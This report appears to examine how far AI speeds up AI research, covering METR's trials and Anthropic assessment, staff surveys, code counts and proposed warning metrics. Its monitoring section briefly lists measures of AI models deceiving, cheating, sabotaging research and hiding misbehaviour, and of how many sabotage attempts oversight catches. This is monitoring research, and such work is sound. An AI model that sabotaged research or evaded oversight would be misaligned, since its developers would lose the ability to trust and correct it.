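
Larger tests would be closer to real AI development but far more expensive. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with university partners, is planning tasks that use up to about 20,000 hours of chip time per attempt, roughly 500 times as much as TasteVal. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, an attempt of that size would cost about $50,000, and testing 20 models six times each on one such task would cost about $6 million.

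## How much AI speeds up researchers: trials, surveys and code counts

Most AI research is now done by people who direct AI systems and build on their output, which tests that give AI a whole problem don't capture. The relevant measure is researcher uplift, or how much AI speeds up researchers. In METR's model of the feedback loop, uplift connects better AI to faster research. Estimates for 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4, partly because people define productivity differently and partly because they are bad at judging their own.

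### METR's randomised trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who earned $150 an hour for working on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown no longer applies, because AI has improved so much since early 2025. The mistaken belief still matters because every survey of uplift relies on people to estimate correctly how they would have done without AI.

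METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative figure means AI saved time.

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
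| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR does not trust either estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

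A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would save 18 of the 65 hours, or 28%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial would find no effect.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, but it can't tell from its data how much larger. The refusals suggest that developers valued AI highly. However, developers in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was not, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

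This problem gets worse as AI improves, because developers lose more time on each task they do without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but would be less like their real work. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, but it expects even more of them would then refuse to take part.

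### Speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a huge speedup on something the project hardly needed. Gains in value are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since a company does not improve its models any sooner by finishing work it would otherwise have skipped.

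METR also asked about value, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. That is growth of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so respondents expected the rise to slow, whereas in an explosion it would be more likely to speed up.

These answers are probably too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

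The first trial gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. If the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.8, or about 1.5. With an equally large error, a reported uplift of 2 would mean a true uplift of about 1.3, and a reported 4 would mean about 2.7. But the error may differ now that people have more experience with AI, and METR knows of no other study that compared beliefs with measured results for the same people.

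### The fourfold uplift at Anthropic

The reported figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question specified projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. But METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate the result. Anthropic also expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower".

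Anthropic's surveys do not yet form a series that could show a trend. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR thought that survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

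Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what else would have to be true if the poll were right. It defines a fourfold uplift as AI helping Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This is a demanding definition. Quadrupling the number of technical staff would help less, because some research steps have to happen one after another.

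The essay then estimates the effect on AI progress. It assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

so a fourfold uplift with the same chips would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Speeding up only the first part gives ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75 times the overall pace.

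A change that large should eventually make Anthropic's models improve noticeably faster. It would also cut the essay's median estimate for when a milestone called Automated Coder will arrive from four years away to about 1.3 years. Redwood Research therefore considers a fourfold uplift very unlikely, and its own low-confidence guess for Anthropic is about 1.55 times.

This argument shows that much depends on the poll, but not that the poll was wrong. The exponent is also uncertain. Redwood Research considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. A 1.3-fold speedup would be hard to see in a capabilities index for a long time.

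Anthropic's reasoning suggests a much weaker link between research productivity and progress. When it released Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If it meant the fourfold uplift from the poll, that would be about 40-fold, whereas Redwood Research's formula requires only about 5.3-fold. Either Anthropic did not take the poll result literally, or it has a much more conservative view of how research productivity turns into progress. The essay asks Anthropic to publish the exact questions and say how seriously it takes the answers.

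### Counting code and agents

Company records do not depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share is weak evidence of how much faster work became, because total code would have grown fivefold if people still wrote as much as before, but might not have changed if AI had replaced most of their typing.

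Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which it gives as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The choice of baseline probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2025. The figure is an average, so a few people with very high output could account for much of the rise. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

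The rise looks smaller outside Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to open-source AI projects submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, or 3.0 times among contributors with detectable AI use. Anthropic's figure is an average, which is more sensitive to a few extreme users than a median is, so the comparison may exaggerate how different Anthropic is.

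OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the work of AI agents instead. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

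An agent may get much more or much less done in a workday than a person, so these figures don't directly measure how much AI speeds up researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that they are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

### When AI leads the work

The best-defined measure of delegation uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each.

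| Level | AI's role |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
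| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic rated Claude at level 4 for 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and at level 3 or higher for more than 90%. A person still made the decisions for most of the work.

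The share that Claude led rose very quickly from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the level. None of the work reached level 5.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months does not mean AI became 26 times as useful. Many tasks may have been near the top of level 3 in February, so a modest improvement could have moved them all into level 4. A newer model might also rate the same work more generously. Anthropic could check for this by having the same model rate records from both dates and comparing some of its ratings with those of people who did the work. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company.

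The 26% figure is also not enough to calculate how much AI speeds up researchers. If AI freed people from 26% of their working time and changed nothing else, they could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). But people still spend time supervising the work that AI leads, which lowers the gain, and AI also saves time on the work where it collaborates, which raises it.

### From eight times the code to faster research

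METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to calculate uplift from Anthropic's code output. Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, the simplest version of the model gives

uplift = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

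This version assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 1 in the formula above. If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, but if it is high, code can largely replace that other work. Kwa calculated what each value would imply if code output rose eightfold.

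| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because either assumption has to fit the eightfold rise in code. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers must have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much. If code can replace other work, they must be coding nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same rise.

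Part of this stability is luck. Near σ = 1, changing σ changes the logarithm of uplift by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or when M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing, which is when a precise answer would matter more.

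The share of time spent coding matters much more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the true share was one third, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2, and less if the share was lower still. But AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Verbose and low-value code

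The calculation also treats every line of code as equally useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, an eightfold rise in lines is only a 4.4-fold rise in useful code.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, and recent models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. But researchers who no longer read all their AI-written code may also fail to notice that it is getting longer.

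Low-value code is harder to rule out. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the links between a project's tasks. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. Useful code would then have increased only about 2.5-fold.

| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift |
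|---|---|---|
| All lines are equally useful | 8 times | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | Less than 8 times | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as long | Less than 4.4 times | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Rush's suggestion, in the simple formula | About 2.5 times | 1.6 |

Kwa's central guess is an uplift of 2.5. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush's suggested correction gives nearly the same uplift as Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, so moderate corrections would remove most of the gap between the estimate based on code counts and the sceptics' estimates.

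Kwa converts uplift into the pace of research using the same exponent as Redwood Research, 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 gives 1.77. Kwa compares this with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled its overall pace of progress, but 1.77 covers only research, not the gains from larger training runs. Including those gains as Redwood Research does lowers the figure to about 1.5. Rush's numbers give about 1.2.

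In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated that the pace had doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Globaia, a website that summarises the estimate. Code output is therefore consistent with the other evidence but too ambiguous to show whether AI is helping a little or nearly doubling the pace.

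### Which measures would give the best warning

An explosion would require uplift to keep rising quickly as models improve, so the trend matters more than the level. The measures below are ranked by how soon they could reveal such a trend.

| Rank | Measure | Possible warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular surveys of value, with the same people and questions | Uplift grows by a larger percentage with each model | People misjudge their own productivity |
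| 2 | Share of each research task that AI leads | AI starts to lead in choosing research directions | Measures automation, not acceleration |
| 3 | Code output, corrected for length and usefulness | Useful code per person rises ever faster | Easy to inflate, and sensitive to assumptions |
| 4 | Randomised trials | Time savings on fixed tasks grow with each model | Slow, and people refuse to work without AI |
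| 5 | Share of code that AI writes | None, because it is already above 80% | Cannot rise much further |

Surveys come first even though their answers are probably too high. If people always overestimate uplift by the same factor, the error cancels when analysts compare one year's answers with the next. METR's threshold for self-sustaining progress is a rise in research productivity of about 15% per capabilities-index point, which would double productivity every five points. Uplift would have to rise even more, because computing power also limits research. Even a crude survey should detect a change that large, provided respondents' bias does not change at the same time.

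METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity how much AI speeds up researchers, because they may judge this more accurately than individual staff. Redwood Research would rather ask employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means, even if they are not a representative sample. A company could survey both groups every quarter at little cost.

Randomised trials rank low because they take months, but they are the only direct check on the surveys' accuracy. A company could run a small trial each year, with fixed tasks and good pay, and ask participants afterwards how much they thought AI had helped. If participants overestimated the uplift by a factor of 1.5 one year and 3 the next, a doubling of reported uplift over the same period would mean that actual uplift had not changed.

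## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR could check Anthropic's account of its own research against the company's internal records. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI research is accelerating at a leading company, although outsiders can check only part of it.

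### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

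METR called its access "unprecedented", according to Mowshowitz. The access included measurements from both main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

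Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed information. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among what METR had to leave out.

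### The central estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

News coverage left out some of these limits. The summary of an Associated Press story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR instead compared the present with a 19-month average, and it considers the link between benchmark scores and broader abilities uncertain.

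The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Months of earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| AECI with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
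| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval for the main analysis understates the total uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. A company trains only a few leading models a year, so adding or removing one could noticeably change the slope.

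The assumption about task difficulty matters even more. An index depends on an estimate of how much harder the last few questions on a benchmark are than the rest. The harder they are, the more a model must have improved to start answering them. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores are compatible with both a 10% acceleration and an almost threefold one. METR also relied on other evidence to reach its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration, but readers can't see most of that evidence.

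Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR gives for the drop to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing it with them could understate its real progress.

### One jump or a lasting change

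Progress across Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting increase in pace. The two can look the same for months. Suppose models used to gain 1 index point a month. If one model brings an extra 6 points and the old pace then resumes, the total gain after six months is 12 points. If the pace instead doubles to 2 points a month, the total is also 12. After a year, the totals are 18 points with the jump and 24 with the faster pace.

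The unreleased models helped separate these possibilities because they extended the record beyond public releases. METR dated every model, released or not, by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. Using public release dates for older models and internal dates for newer ones would have exaggerated recent progress.

The estimate was already about 1.7 without the newest internal models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, therefore overstates the difference when he says that the acceleration is visible only when analysts include internal models. Adding the newest ones mainly made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But they had not yet been publicly released, so outsiders could not test them.

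### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but growth at the old rate would only have sustained the old pace of progress.

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI, such as hiring more researchers, running more experiments or having a lucky series of good ideas. METR judged that such factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

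Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both could be right about their own work, but roughly fifteen interviews are too few to measure how common each experience was.

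The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace.

| Overall pace relative to before | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
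| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

AI could therefore be responsible for most of a doubling in pace without having doubled it alone. The calculation also treats the two causes as separate, but newly hired researchers may achieve more because they have AI, and it is unclear which cause should get the credit for that.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The 80% figure is therefore harder to evaluate than the 1.9 figure, because readers can ask how different assumptions change an index but cannot reconstruct how METR weighed hiring against AI.

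### Staff who feel twelve times faster

Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much AI helped them. In October they estimated, on average, that the best model available inside the company sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave the polls little weight.

METR had already criticised a more formal Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In Slack polls, colleagues can also see each other's emoji, which may influence their votes, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to answer. The average can't be compared directly with the fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll, which asked a different question about output.

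Cotra nevertheless finds that the twelvefold figure fits METR's estimate surprisingly well. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher uplift of four to nine at first, and more to sustain it. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this. But the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the uplift now needed may be about ten.

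The match is weaker after rough corrections for how people misjudge their productivity. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which would reduce 12 to 8. In METR's later survey, the gain in value was only about half to two-thirds of the gain in speed, which would further reduce 8 to about 4 or 5. Both corrections come from other people using other models, so the result is only illustrative. It is still high enough to allow a substantial acceleration, but a poll result of 12 is consistent with a wide range of actual gains.

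### People still lead the most important work

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the parts of model training that matter most. Researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it soon could. For now, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people do research, so recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun at Anthropic.

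If AI takes over the most important research too, it could remove people from the slowest steps; otherwise, those steps will increasingly hold back the rest. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR could identify no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further within a year. This finding may matter more to the question of an intelligence explosion than the doubling, which a one-time speed-up could also explain. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR published no forecasts for future models and no separate figures for each stage of training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which possible bottlenecks METR considered or how strong the evidence against each one was.

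### A slow baseline and saturated benchmarks

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If the normal earlier pace was 36% higher than the baseline METR used, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.4.

The industry as a whole was progressing quickly then. Epoch AI dates its 90% acceleration in the best score from any developer to April 2024, a month after METR's baseline begins. Anthropic may therefore have fallen behind during a fast period and then caught up. This explanation would become less plausible if Anthropic kept up the new pace after drawing level with its competitors.

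Anthropic's best models are also increasingly close to the maximum score on its benchmarks. This saturation usually hides progress, so the true acceleration could be larger than METR measured. But it also makes the estimate depend more on a few very hard questions and on analysts' assumptions about them. The 1.9 estimate is therefore less precise, though saturation gives little reason to assume it is too high.

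Salvaggio's broader criticism is that METR does not say what kinds of tests it evaluated. If computers can grade most of them, rapid gains might reflect training on similar problems and be weak evidence of the ability to choose research directions. METR partly answers this criticism by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Many steps in AI research are well specified, including writing the code for an experiment and making a program run faster, so gains on such tasks can still speed up research. It is unclear how long they can do so before choosing what to try next becomes the main constraint.

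Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their finding merely reflected their expectations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. In September, Anthropic published its own estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5.

### The stock-market listing

METR published its report about two weeks before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. Evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster could help sell shares. Salvaggio also says that Anthropic commissioned the report. Anthropic agreed to the assessment and provided access, but METR says it received no payment.

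Anthropic's statements in August are hard to explain as simple exaggeration for investors. In its public risk report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

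Anthropic chose the more modest public description. The company also had a reason to prefer a lower number, because a doubling was close to the level that would trigger a warning under its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

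The listing could have influenced which documents Anthropic provided and which passages it redacted, even though METR wrote the conclusions. That is a reason for people who don't depend on Anthropic for access to check the evidence. But the listing doesn't explain why the METR staff who saw the evidence would mostly agree on a figure of about two.

### The redactions

Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied to the report on X. In comments reported by the Associated Press and quoted by Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and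 could show competitors how to go faster.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. McCandlish's argument has some merit, because describing what made research faster could accelerate AI development elsewhere. It is weaker for results that reveal only how fast a company is progressing. A month later, Kaplan followed OpenAI's example and published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which suggests that companies can release some sensitive measurements when they want to.

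Publishing everything would probably not settle the size of the acceleration. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and says lawmakers should want to see the full report. A second team with the same access as METR could test how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgement. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If those evaluators estimated the acceleration separately, the spread between their figures would show how much evaluators can disagree about the same evidence.

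## Thresholds, reporting and what monitoring would miss

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Few other measurements have a threshold. A measurement can serve as an alarm only if someone decides in advance which result should trigger a response and what that response should be.

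### Fourteen ways to measure research automation

Chan and colleagues sort their fourteen metrics into four groups. Five come from experiments on AI systems.

| Metric | How to compute it | Leads or lags | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Results on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas to test | Leads | Models soon reach the maximum score, and real research is messier |
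| AI, people and mixed teams compared | Results of all three on the same tasks | Leads | People's skills vary, and some tasks favour one kind of team |
| Tests of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Leads | Does not show whether AI would attempt sabotage without instructions |
| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, sabotage or cheat in test settings | Leads | Test settings are simpler than real research |
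| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Lags | Does not show what caused the gain |

Outside researchers can run most of these tests, but only the company can fully test its own oversight systems. Comparing mixed teams of people and AI with AI alone could show when human review stops helping. If people mostly check the AI's work and the mixed team still does better, their checking is improving the results. If the advantage disappears, the company has less reason to keep paying for human review.

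Bodkin and colleagues call research tests a lagging indicator, while Chan and colleagues call them a leading one. Both are accurate, because the tests lead automation but lag behind the progress that produced the model being tested. Nobody can test a model before it exists.

The next two metrics come from staff surveys. In the first, staff report how AI affects their productivity on each kind of task, which lets a company compare its safety teams with the teams that make models more capable. In the second, they report how AI contributed to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. A company could add questions to its existing approval forms for such decisions about whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Both surveys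 mostly measure changes that have already happened, although staff can also say how much acceleration they expect over the next six months.

The remaining seven metrics use company records. Three track daily work, and the last four track how the company is organised.

| Metric | How to compute it | Leads or lags | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Share of time on each activity, recorded by software that classifies what is on their screens | Lags | Changes with company priorities, and misses thinking away from the screen |
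| Defects in AI-produced work | Share of outputs with defects, and how long people take to find them | Lags | A low figure may mean that reviewers miss AI's errors |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI's attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Lags | Misses attempts that nobody detects |
| Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers in each team, and how widely their performance varies | Lags | Also changes with funding and the job market |
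| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Lags | Customer demand changes the shares |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Lags | Rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
| AI permissions | List of actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Can lead, because permission may come before use | Staff may approve requests without examining them |

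The capital share can mislead when used alone. If a company spends $4 billion on computing power and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. Doubling the computing budget to train a larger model would raise the share to 89%, even if AI did no more of the research than before. Data on how the company uses its chips would distinguish this from automation, which should increase internal AI use relative to use by customers.

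Steady or growing headcount could give false reassurance. People become more valuable when AI makes them more productive, so a company may keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that need a person. Staff numbers might therefore fall only after most of the acceleration has happened.

Companies hold nearly all the data these metrics need. Outsiders can estimate researcher numbers from sources such as LinkedIn, and can use companies' spending to roughly estimate how they use their computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The candidates they name are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use and capital share.

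The metrics may also change very little at the most important moment. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must happen in order, and each takes a person one day. If AI does 18 of them almost instantly, the project takes about two days. If AI does 19, it takes about one. Automating the last step removes the human delay entirely, so progress might then depend only on computing power. But the automated share would rise only from 95% to 100%, the same five-point increase as for the step before.

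Bodkin and colleagues object mainly that Chan and colleagues do not say what value of any metric would mean too much risk. Without such a threshold, a company could publish all fourteen metrics every quarter and never have to act on them.

### What Anthropic could rule out in February

Anthropic did set a value in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. The policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, based the threshold on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, used less exact language from the company's recommendations to the whole industry. Those recommendations concern AI that can fully automate, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

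Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was well short of this and that the risk from automated research was "very low". Its tests gave only limited support for that conclusion. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. For another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could not rule out that it was equivalent, though it didn't prove that it was.

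Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff, which asked whether better supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that nobody thought this more likely than not. Participants said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

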